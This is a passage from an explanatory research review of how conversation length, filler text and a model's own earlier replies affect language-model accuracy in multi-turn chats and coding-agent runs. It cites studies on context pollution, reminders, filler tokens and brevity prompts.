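The average published chat, at about 5,800 tokens, is shorter than the shortest inputs in *LEAPS* and *ATLAS*. But Claude Code's agent histories on SWE-bench Pro averaged 68,700 to 80,100 tokens, in the middle of the range where the models in the document test lost accuracy. An agent's work also resembles the harder tasks, since it has to know the current state of files it has edited several times. The newest models may lose less accuracy (*LEAPS* doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5), but length is still most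 likely to cause errors in long coding runs.

Filler's share of this loss is probably small. In the invented agent run, filler makes up 7.5% of the text each step adds, so an 80,000-token history would contain at most 6,000 tokens of it. If accuracy falls evenly by 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, removing those 6,000 tokens would recover about 0.6 points. Removing the 5,800 filler tokens from the 30-turn chat would recover almost the same amount. This estimate is crude, because accuracy may drop suddenly and filler isn't a document, but it indicates the rough size of the effect if filler does no more harm per token than other text.

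### Is filler a strong distractor?

Whether filler does more harm than other text depends on how closely it resembles the information needed to answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of useless text to problems from 11 test sets: random documents, random conversations from WildChat, and text that a language model wrote to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. The table gives average scores for four of the seven models they tested.

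| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Random chat | Look-alike text |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |

Look-alike text did the most harm to all four models. The averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst results, so they hide large differences between tasks. On three tests of answering questions from documents, random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 0.8 to 2.4 points, while look-alike text lowered it by about 50 points on two of them. But on customer-service tasks that required tools, even random chats lowered its score from 74.8 to 40.0. An unrelated conversation can therefore do almost no harm or a lot, depending on the task that follows.

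Lee and colleagues also sorted the added text by its similarity to the question. As similarity rose, the models reasoned for longer and answered less accurately. Adding longer text did not lengthen the reasoning. They conclude that misleading content confused the models, and that the longer reasoning was not simply a response to more input. The evidence on length is weaker than the evidence on similarity because it covers only how much the models wrote, not how often they were right.

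Earlier results support this. When Liu and colleagues replaced their on-topic passages with random ones, every model became more accurate, although the answer's position still mattered. In Chroma's tests, one misleading sentence lowered accuracy and four lowered it further. For example, when the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, the misleading sentences included advice from a college professor and advice that the writer had once thought the best "but not anymore". Chroma also found that all 18 models did worse when the surrounding text was coherent than when its sentences were shuffled.

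None of these experiments used filler from a model's own replies, but they suggest that some kinds do more harm than others. A greeting or an offer of help has nothing in common with most later questions, so it should be a weak distractor. Recaps and restated instructions are on topic, and they point the model to the right answer as long as they remain accurate. Once the user changes the budget or the deadline, an old recap becomes much like Chroma's outdated advice, and a conversation with a recap in every reply may contain several versions of the same detail. A short outdated recap could do more harm than a long greeting. To separate the effect of a reply's content from the effect of its length, an experiment has to replace the reply with other text of the same length.

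### More turns or denser turns?

A history of a given length can consist of many short exchanges or a few long ones. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *AgentLongBench*, using a guessing game. An agent has to identify a hidden Pokémon or, in another version, an item with a coded name. It searches for candidates with a tool, makes a guess, and learns which attributes of the guess are right.

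In the terse version, the tool returns only the candidates that match every attribute in the search. In the wordy version, it returns a full list for each attribute, and the agent must find the candidates that appear in every list. The researchers kept the total length about the same, so the terse version had far more turns, sometimes hundreds. They then asked models about the finished games. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy at 128,000 tokens and the average amount of text a model has to go through to collect the evidence for an answer.

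| Tool results | Question about | Text to go through, in tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Terse, many turns | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Wordy, few turns | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Terse, many turns | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Wordy, few turns | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

The model was more accurate with the wordy version when the question was about feedback, and with the terse version when the answer was in the lists. The wordy version helped with feedback questions because the feedback was spread over fewer turns and the model could ignore the long lists. All four results come from histories of the same length, so length can't explain why accuracy ranged from 25% to 68%. The order of the results matches the amount of text the model had to go through.

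The wordy text in this experiment came from the tool. A rule-based program played the games and produced the histories, so GPT-4.1 was answering questions about text it had not written. The wordy version's advantage also depends on the fixed total length, because longer tool results left room for fewer turns. In a real conversation, filler in a reply makes the history longer without removing any turns. Extra text reduces the number of turns only if it answers something the user would otherwise have had to ask.

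## Do a model's earlier replies lead its later ones astray?

A model's earlier replies can lead its later ones astray. If a model guesses at a detail the user hasn't given yet, the guess stays in the history, and later replies may build on it even after the user supplies the real detail. When researchers remove the earlier replies, models often do better on tasks that the user explains over several turns, although results get worse for some models and tasks. Most of the harm in these experiments seems to come from mistakes and premature assumptions, and there is little evidence that wordiness itself causes it.

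### Tasks that arrive piece by piece

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. They split each of 600 tasks into small pieces, which they call shards. One school maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded conversation, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the speed, the target and the melting in separate messages.

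A language model played the user, chose which piece to reveal next and reworded it to fit the conversation. The tested model could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so the tested model could make several attempts.

As controls, the researchers also gave models the whole task in one message, either in its original form or as a list of all the pieces. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

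| Task | What the model writes | Original task | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | A database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math | The answer to a word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
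| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across 15 models and all six tasks, scores were 39% lower on average in the sharded conversation than on the original task. When models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so splitting and rewording the task explain little of the drop.

The researchers ran each conversation ten times to see whether models had become less capable or less consistent. They measured two things for each task:

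aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

A model that averages 60% may have limited aptitude, always solving six tasks out of ten and never the other four, or it may be unreliable, solving each task in six runs out of ten. In sharded conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely token almost every time, cut GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 points when it received the whole task at once. In sharded conversations, it was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature at zero too. Feedback from earlier replies would produce this pattern, because a small difference in an early reply becomes part of the input for every later reply.

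Splitting a task across several messages doesn't always make the results worse. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a German document about as well when the user sent it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas a new condition in a programming task can change the whole function.

Another test comes closer to showing that the earlier conversation does harm. At the end of a sharded conversation, the simulated user restated everything as a list in one message, and GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. When the model received the same list with no earlier conversation, it scored 90.9, about 14 points higher. The earlier conversation includes the user's messages as well as the model's replies, so this result alone can't show that the replies were responsible.

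#### Early answers and growing answers

In the Code and Math tasks, Laban and Hayashi found that conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to make up missing details, and the researchers suggest that these then conflict with what the user says later. This is only a correlation, since the problems that models answer early may differ from those where they wait.

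Answers also grew over the conversation in three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length. A model's first attempt was about as long as an answer to the original task, but each later attempt was longer. The final answers tended to be 20% to 300% longer than those from a single message. Even programs that passed every test averaged 850 characters after a sharded conversation, versus 668 when the model had the whole task from the start.

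The researchers measured only the program, query or summary in each reply and left out the surrounding explanations, so conversational filler doesn't account for the extra length. They attribute the growth to earlier guesses, which the model keeps and adds to when it should have removed them. An early error can therefore make later text longer, which makes it harder to treat long replies as the cause of errors.

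The newest of these 15 models date from spring 2025. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models on the same kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sharded version lowered average scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for the small Qwen3-14B. The newer models lost less but still did clearly worse than when given the whole task at once.

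### What do models carry over?

Sharded conversations are artificial, and a real user may change the subject or correct the model. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) checked real chats for context pollution, their term for errors, assumptions or style carrying over from earlier replies into later ones. They had GPT-5.2 reply to the users' messages in 150 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each reply for pollution. Haiku flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), and 59 of the conversations had at least one flagged reply.

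| Type | Flagged replies | What happens |
| --- | ---: | --- |
| Intent override | 39 | The reply follows an earlier reply's assumptions or structure and misses what the user now wants |
| Code carryover | 30 | The reply reuses faulty code, or the syntax of a language the user has since dropped |
| Factual hallucination carryover | 27 | The reply repeats a false claim |
| Reasoning trace carryover | 6 | The reply repeats wordy reasoning or habits of style |
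| Formula carryover | 1 | The reply applies an earlier formula wrongly |

(The counts in the paper add up to 103, one fewer than its total.)

In one conversation, the user asked for code to plot data with UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions. GPT-5.2 wrote a function that measured distances with a setting called Jaccard. Two turns later, the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", naming a different method. The model rewrote the function for t-SNE but kept the Jaccard setting, which Huang and colleagues count as a bug. When they removed the earlier replies, the model wrote the t-SNE function without that setting.

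A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, made a factual error that spread in the same way. In a research paper about child narrators, it listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, both of which have adult narrators. The user then asked for an abstract and supplied new text that mentioned neither book, but the model included both in the abstract.

The 14.3% figure depends on one model's judgment. The model's average confidence in the three common types was about 0.75, and the researchers checked only a subset of the flagged replies by hand. They also selected conversations of five to ten turns on topics such as coding, maths and writing, so the share could differ in shorter or more casual chats.

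#### A control that proves less than it seems

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the length of the history, rather than its content, caused the pollution. For flagged replies of the three common types, they replaced every earlier reply in the conversation with unrelated text of the same length, using random Python code for code cases and Wikipedia passages for the others. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the same judge flagged none of the new replies.

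The result was almost inevitable, because the judge looked only for material carried over from earlier replies, and the model can't carry over a false claim that is no longer in the history. A new reply could have been worse in some other respect without being flagged. The researchers also retested only replies that the judge had already flagged, and some of those might not have been flagged on a second attempt even with the original history. The result confirms that specific errors come from specific earlier text, but it doesn't show that the length of that text is harmless.

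The unrelated text was also easy to recognise. In one new reply, GPT-5.2 called its earlier replies "unrelated garbage text" and apologised for them. Ordinary filler is fluent and on topic, so a model has less reason to disregard it.

### Taking the replies out

To test whether earlier replies make answers worse overall, Huang and colleagues used 103 of the sharded maths problems, whose answers can be scored. They replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder and left the user's messages in place. The models recovered part of the accuracy they had lost. In the cases that improved, the full history had often contained a detail the model had invented or some faulty reasoning. In one case, faulty reasoning had led a model to conclude that a problem was impossible.

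*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 48 of these problems, each spread over four to nine turns. Three models answered every problem twice, once with their earlier replies in the history and once with only the user's messages. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Model | With earlier replies | User's messages only |
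| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

With their earlier replies kept, GPT-4o mini scored 21 percentage points lower and Mistral 7B scored 29 points lower. Llama 4 Scout scored 10 points lower, which could be due to chance. Across the three models, only the version without replies succeeded in 34 cases, and only the version with them succeeded in five.

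Mistral often failed by repeating a pattern set by its earlier replies, even though those replies contained no false statement. Şenol required every reply to end with either a final answer or a line saying that the model needed more information. After writing several times that it needed more information, Mistral tended to write it again at the last turn, when the user had already supplied everything. The earlier lines had been reasonable when Mistral wrote them.

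Removing the replies also shortens the input and moves the user's messages closer together. Şenol therefore attributes the loss to the overall effect of keeping the replies and does not claim that their content alone explains it.

#### Separating content from length

Li and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale and added a control for length. They took finished sharded conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and left the user's messages unchanged. The model then wrote its final answer again.

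Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.041. Some changes were much larger, with scores rising by 0.223 on Actions and falling by 0.133 on Code. Four of the five models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149.

The same split appears within the tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong, where replacing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Earlier replies can contain useful work, such as a draft program that already handles most of what the user wants, and without it the model has to start again. This could explain the loss on Code, but it is only a guess.

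For the length control, Li and colleagues repeated the word "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. They compared the three versions on 264 conversations.

| Earlier replies | Change in score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | ---: | --- |
| One neutral word each | +0.069 | 0.024 to 0.115 |
| Neutral words, original length | +0.068 | 0.027 to 0.110 |

The gains are larger than in the full set because the 264 conversations are a different sample, drawn evenly from each combination of model and task. The gains from the two versions are almost equal, which means that shortening the history added no measurable benefit once the content was gone. The interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so a small effect of length in either direction remains possible.

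This is a better test than the one with random Wikipedia text, because Li and colleagues scored the final answers against known solutions instead of looking for carried-over errors. But it covers only short replies. The 264 conversations averaged fewer than five earlier replies, and the researchers capped each reply at 1,000 tokens, so the replaced text averaged less than 5,000 tokens per conversation. Most of the losses from length described in the previous section appeared at 30,000 tokens or more. One word repeated hundreds of times may also be easier to ignore than ordinary prose.

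#### One reply at a time

To find out which replies hurt performance, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the whole task. They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite every later reply, keeping the user messages the same. They repeated this for each of the other earlier replies, about six per conversation.

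In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these replacements raised the final score. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, replacing a single reply could turn failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations. But on average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation left the score unchanged, while 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it.

Some of these rescues are probably luck, because the researchers started with conversations that had gone badly and gave the model about six chances to do better in each. In 60 of the conversations, they also reran the replacement with the largest effect. All three runs gave the same result (helped, hurt or made no difference) in 43 of them, and the result varied in the other 17.

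The effect of replacing a reply had almost no correlation with how far the reply was from the user's final message (−0.005), so a wrong assumption in the second reply can matter as much as one in the sixth.

All these experiments artificially keep the user's messages the same, whatever the model replies. A real user might object to a wrong answer, and would certainly write something different after receiving only "Acknowledged". The results show how the model responds to its history, but they don't predict how a whole conversation would have gone with better replies.

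### When errors build on one another

The conversations described so far were short. In a second study, Şenol wrote conversations of 100 turns in which a model had to track something that kept changing, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each user message reported one or more events and asked a question with an exact answer.

One error can carry through to later answers. Suppose a warehouse holds 120 crates and receives 40, but the model says the total is now 150. The user then reports that 25 crates have left. If the model recalculates from the user's messages, it gets the correct 135. If it starts from its own last answer, it gets 125, and every later answer based on that figure will also be ten crates short.

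Şenol tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and all three became much less accurate as conversations went on. They answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions didn't cause the drop, because accuracy after turn 20 was still only 10% to 14% in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout.

For comparison, Şenol replaced the whole history with a short summary of the current state, which a separate program calculated and which was therefore always correct. In the easy conversations, the models then answered 82% to 86% of the questions after turn 20 correctly. This large gap doesn't measure the harm done by earlier replies alone, because the summary also shortens the input and tracks the state for the model. Şenol points out that no version of the test removed only the replies and kept the user's messages,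 so nobody can say how much of the collapse the replies caused. The models are also old and fairly weak. Şenol tried a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, but even the hardest questions in the test were too easy for it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) likewise reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model's mistakes in a long task make further mistakes more likely, because the model conditions on them. Huang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that larger models are no less prone to this.

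A user may see no sign that anything is wrong. Şenol had GPT-4o mini answer each message three times and measured how similar the answers were. As accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. A measure of whether each reply contradicted itself got only slightly worse. A model that has the wrong number of crates can still do correct arithmetic with it, and do it the same way every time.

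### Is wordiness or error to blame?

Laban and Hayashi offer the most direct evidence against long replies. They sorted each model's ten runs on the same task by average reply length and compared the scores, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the result.

| Task | Shortest fifth | Longest fifth |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Code | 55.3 | 42.5 |
| Database | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Actions | 41.5 | 50.8 |
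| Data-to-text | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Math | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| Summary | 15.4 | 10.3 |

On five of the six tasks, runs with longer replies scored lower. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a longer reply usually contains more assumptions, which can confuse the model in later turns. The two reasoning models in their study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did, and their scores fell just as much in sharded conversations.

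But failure can also make replies longer. Each conversation ended at the first correct answer, and answers got longer with each attempt, so runs that kept failing accumulated more long answers. Reply length may also partly reflect how early the model answered, since a short reply may be a question to the user and a long one is more likely to be a premature answer.

Scores also fell on captions and summaries, where neither problem applies because the model had to answer at every turn and was scored on a scale. For captions, greetings, recaps and offers of help can't have caused the drop, because the instructions were to write only the caption. The measure compares each caption with reference captions, so it may penalise long captions directly.

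The exception is Actions, where longer replies went with higher scores in Laban and Hayashi's runs. Yet this is also the task where models gained the most when Li and colleagues removed earlier replies. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that replies can do a lot of harm without being unusually long.

The pollution that Huang and colleagues found is consistent with this. Only six of the 104 flagged replies involved wordy reasoning or style carrying over, less than 1% of all the replies checked. Most of the rest involved code, facts or a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. The true number for style could be higher, because the judge was told to flag only clear harm and might not have counted a reply that was merely longer than necessary.

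Wordy replies seem to make later ones wordier. When Huang and colleagues replaced earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, the median new reply was about 25% shorter. In one conversation about training neural networks, the user first asked why a certain division helps, then asked whether it would slow learning after a change in the data. With the full history, the model wrote 11,153 characters, most of them about the first question. With summaries, it wrote 3,754 characters and addressed the second question directly. The summaries removed content as well as excess words, so it is unclear which removal led to the shorter replies.

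Filler can also carry errors. When a model restates its instructions, it can include its own misreading of the task, and its closing recap can repeat a false conclusion. Repetition might make such an error harder for the model to correct, but none of these studies tested that. A test would need to delete only the filler from earlier replies and leave everything else, including the mistakes.

Suppose the agent in the invoice example had wrongly reported that reports.py was free of the fault. Cutting the greeting, the generic caveat and the closing offer would make its report much shorter, but every later step could still rely on the false statement. On the present evidence, the false statement is a greater danger than the padding, at least in short conversations. Wordiness adds to the risk mainly when the extra words contain guesses or repeat a mistake.

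## Can a model write less without doing worse?

A model can often write less without measurable harm if it cuts text that neither the reader nor the model uses. Cutting the reasoning before an answer is riskier, and even some repetition improves answers. Telling a coding agent to be brief shortens its output only slightly, because most of that output is reasoning, code and tool calls.

### Why written reasoning can pay for itself

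A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and a problem with several stages may need more than one token's worth. Writing out an intermediate result lets the model use it as input for the next stage. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 + 89 can write 408 first, and then it only has to add 89. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both the multiplication and the addition before it writes the first digit.

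Text can only improve what the model writes after it. Reasoning before an answer can therefore change the answer, while a recap afterward may affect later turns but not the answer it repeats.

Reasoning can also save context by preventing failed steps. Suppose each step of an agent run adds g tokens to the history, and reasoning adds r more. A run of n steps with reasoning adds n(g + r) tokens, while a run of N steps without it adds Ng. Reasoning leaves the shorter history if

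r/g < N/n − 1

On ADE-Bench, Gemma averaged 18.0 steps with reasoning and 108.8 without. If the other text in each step had stayed the same length, the reasoning could have been about five times as long as that text before the runs with reasoning used more context than the runs without it. This is an extreme case, because the version without reasoning got stuck retrying failed edits.

A smaller gain can be enough to offset the context used by extra reasoning. In the invented agent run from earlier sections, 80 steps of 2,000 tokens add 160,000 tokens to the history. If 300 extra tokens of reasoning per step shorten the run to 69 steps, the total falls to 158,700. The run then uses slightly less context, but it probably takes longer because the model writes 55,200 tokens instead of 40,000.

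### Does repeating the prompt help?

A model reads in one direction, so when a question follows a list, the model processes the list without any information from the question. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the whole prompt twice, so that the model read the second copy with the first already in its context.

In tests of seven models without reasoning, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none, though the threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1). The gain was largest on a task designed to show the effect, which asks for the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on that task rose from 21% to 97%. As expected, multiple-choice questions gained more when the options came before the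 question than after it.

Extra length doesn't explain the gains, because padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help. Repeating the prompt also didn't change the length of the answers. Because the model reads the second copy during prefill, repetition slowed the answers only for very long requests to the Claude models.

The benefit of repeating the request nearly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. Repetition helped in five of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. The researchers had expected this, because written reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the request.

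Repeating only part of the prompt may not improve results. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), Shaier repeated just the question on three reading tests and found no gain or loss. The earlier test with Wikipedia passages also found little gain from putting the question both before and after the passages.

These experiments suggest that opening a reply by restating the request might help a model that doesn't reason first, because the model can attend to the whole prompt as it writes the restatement. None of the studies tested restatements in replies, however. A reasoning model has usually had the chance to restate the request before its visible reply begins. A developer who wants the benefit can also repeat the prompt in the input for a single call, without storing the second copy in the history.

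### Reminders during a long task

Restating a goal may be more useful late in a conversation, when many messages have followed the original statement. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drift No More?* with three small and medium-sized open models that played customers of a shop or an airline. Each customer had a goal, which the researchers restated at turns 4 and 7 in some runs.

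At each turn, they compared the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 gave to possible next tokens. Their measure of drift, D, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. They then fitted a line to the change in drift from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, high drift tends to fall and low drift tends to rise, so D settles around −a/b. In these conversations, drift levelled off even without reminders. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6. A language model scored how well the simulated customers kept to their goals and profiles, and these scores rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

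Being close to GPT-4.1 doesn't guarantee success at a task, and simulating a customer is simpler than working as an agent. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured completed tasks instead. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, watched an agent work. At every step, it updated notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts, then either wrote the agent a reminder or stayed silent. Each reminder appeared only in the agent's next call, so old reminders didn't build up in its history.

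| Agent | Test | Without reminders | With reminders |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench (customer service) | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench (customer service) | 66.2% | 68.7% |

In one case, an airline customer claimed Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary member. Without reminders, the agent accepted the claim and paid compensation. In the other version, a second model reminded the agent to rely on the records.

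Sonnet may have improved partly because a stronger model helped it. When Opus 4.6 wrote reminders for another copy of itself, that copy solved only two more of the 85 Terminal-Bench tasks, which could easily be chance. A small open model that had not been trained to write reminders made the agent it was helping slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues also varied how much Sonnet received on τ²-Bench. In this comparison, Sonnet passed 61.2% of the tasks when the second model could stay silent, 61.5% when the second model had to write a reminder at every step, and 58.6% when Sonnet received all the notes at every step. The gap between 61.2% and 58.6% is about seven of 278 conversations, so the evidence that reminders help Sonnet is stronger than the evidence on how selective they should be.

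A recap at the end of every reply is a poor substitute for these reminders. It repeats what the model has just done, whether or not the next step needs it, and it stays in the history. The useful reminders restated a requirement or a failed attempt just as the agent was about to ignore it. They also took a lot of computation, since the second model ran at every step.

### Can meaningless tokens improve an answer?

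Some researchers place meaningless text, such as a row of dots, before an answer to give the model more positions at which to process the problem. They call this text "filler tokens". *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that repeating a question back to the user could serve the same purpose, but reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests with filler tokens than without.

More recent models sometimes benefit from filler characters. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted spaces, full stops, dashes and similar characters into prompts for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained up to 12.4 percentage points, while larger ones usually gained much less. The filler tokens worked best directly before the word "Answer:". Adding too many lowered accuracy, and with more than 1,024 of them,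 accuracy on mostly four-option questions nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, about the level of guessing.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found larger gains in a much larger model, DeepSeek V3, when it had to answer without written reasoning. Filler tokens raised its accuracy from 54% to 72% on problems such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on short chains of equations, but only from 21% to 24% when the model had to recall two facts and add them.

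Written reasoning works differently from dots. Brauer and colleagues traced the intermediate values inside the model as it solved the equations. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down, but when it produced dots, the values were spread across them in much the same order as when it answered immediately.

DeepSeek V3 was also among the models that gained nothing when Leviathan and colleagues padded prompts with full stops. The two teams used different tasks, and the other team's prompts included worked examples that already contained filler tokens, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and the prompt.

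So a polite opening could in principle help a model by delaying its answer, though none of these studies tested greetings. Only text between the question and the answer could help this way, since tokens placed before the question didn't help DeepSeek V3 and a closing recap comes after the answer. The delay also matters less for a model that has already written hundreds of reasoning tokens. Ordinary prose might not work as well as dots, either. Scrambled sequences of numbers or letters, for example, raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the Mozart type of question by about 10 points less than orderly ones did.

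### How much does a brevity instruction save?

An instruction to be brief saves no more than the text it affects. If visible messages make up a share m of the output, and the instruction cuts them by a fraction c, total output falls by

m × c

If messages are 10% of the output and the instruction halves them, output falls by 5%, for example from 20,000 tokens to 19,000. If the agent's output makes up 40% of the text that each step adds, the history grows only 2% more slowly.

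Two tests of a popular terse-style prompt called Caveman show this limit in practice. The prompt makes a coding agent write in clipped phrases but leaves code and commands unchanged, and its makers advertise that it saves 65% of output tokens. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, compared Claude Code with and without the prompt in *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026), and Cavaglione did the same in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks* (2026).

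| | JetBrains | Cavaglione |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Tasks compared | 82 from SkillsBench | 92 from SWE-bench Pro |
| Change in output tokens | −8.5% | −14% |
| Result without Caveman | average score 0.326 | 86 tasks solved |
| Result with Caveman | average score 0.311 | 83 tasks solved |

Both results were slightly worse with the prompt, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the JetBrains test, the agent scored higher with Caveman on eight tasks, lower on ten and the same on 64.

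Caveman cut the agent's total output by 14%, or about 2,100 tokens per task. Cavaglione found that prose made up only 13.3% of normal output and treats this as the most the prompt could save, which would mean that Caveman did about as well as it could. But prose still made up 9.5% of the shorter output. Going by these percentages, prose fell from about 2,030 tokens per task to 1,250, so well over half the total saving came from tool calls and code. Either the prompt changed what the agent did, or the agent happened to do less in those runs.

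The agent wrote more with Caveman on 34% of the tasks. In one case, it fixed the fault, then explored the rest of the code and edited a second file that didn't need changing. Its output doubled and its tool calls rose from 24 to 69. Cavaglione suggests that a model told to be terse uses the tokens it saves to do more work. But the increases could well be due to chance, because each task ran only once in each version. As noted earlier, an agent's runs on the same bug can differ about twofold in cost with no change of instructions, so one doubled run is weak evidence that the prompt was responsible.

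JetBrains had similar results. Its first trial, with ten tasks, showed a saving of 29.5%, which shrank to 6.7% when the testers ran each task three times. In the full test, the Caveman runs produced fewer output tokens but cost 11.6% more. The increase came from one task, which passed 200,000 tokens of context, where the price rises, and cost $8.29 instead of $0.33. Without that task, the Caveman runs were about 10% cheaper.

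#### Short questions

Brevity instructions can cut a much larger share of an answer that is mostly prose. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, told models to use fewer than 50 words on maths problems and 10 on reading questions. The larger models' median answer fell from 197 tokens to 78. Their accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points, while the smaller models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

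The gain is much less impressive than it looks. Hakim tested brevity on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. The large models started at 40.2% accuracy on these problems, so almost any change to the prompt could correct more answers than it could make wrong. Testing the other 1,370 problems would have shown whether brevity also makes correct answers wrong.

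Even on the chosen problems, shorter answers weren't always better. Hakim reports that accuracy declined for both sizes of model when the prompt asked for the final answer alone, which cut the median to 57 tokens. The difference between 78 tokens and 57 is small, but the stricter prompt removed the room for working through the problem.

### A word limit that Anthropic withdrew

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added word limits to Claude Code's system prompt. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final response, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the new model tended to be verbose, which made it smarter on hard problems but also used more tokens.

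Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. On one evaluation, the limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or report how many tokens the limit saved. It also says that the limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the 3% drop may not apply elsewhere. Unlike an instruction to cut filler, a 25-word limit on text between tool calls restricts diagnoses and plans as well as announcements. Anthropic's exception for tasks that needed more detail covered only the final response. The restriction on diagnoses and plans could explain the drop, though Anthropic gives no cause.

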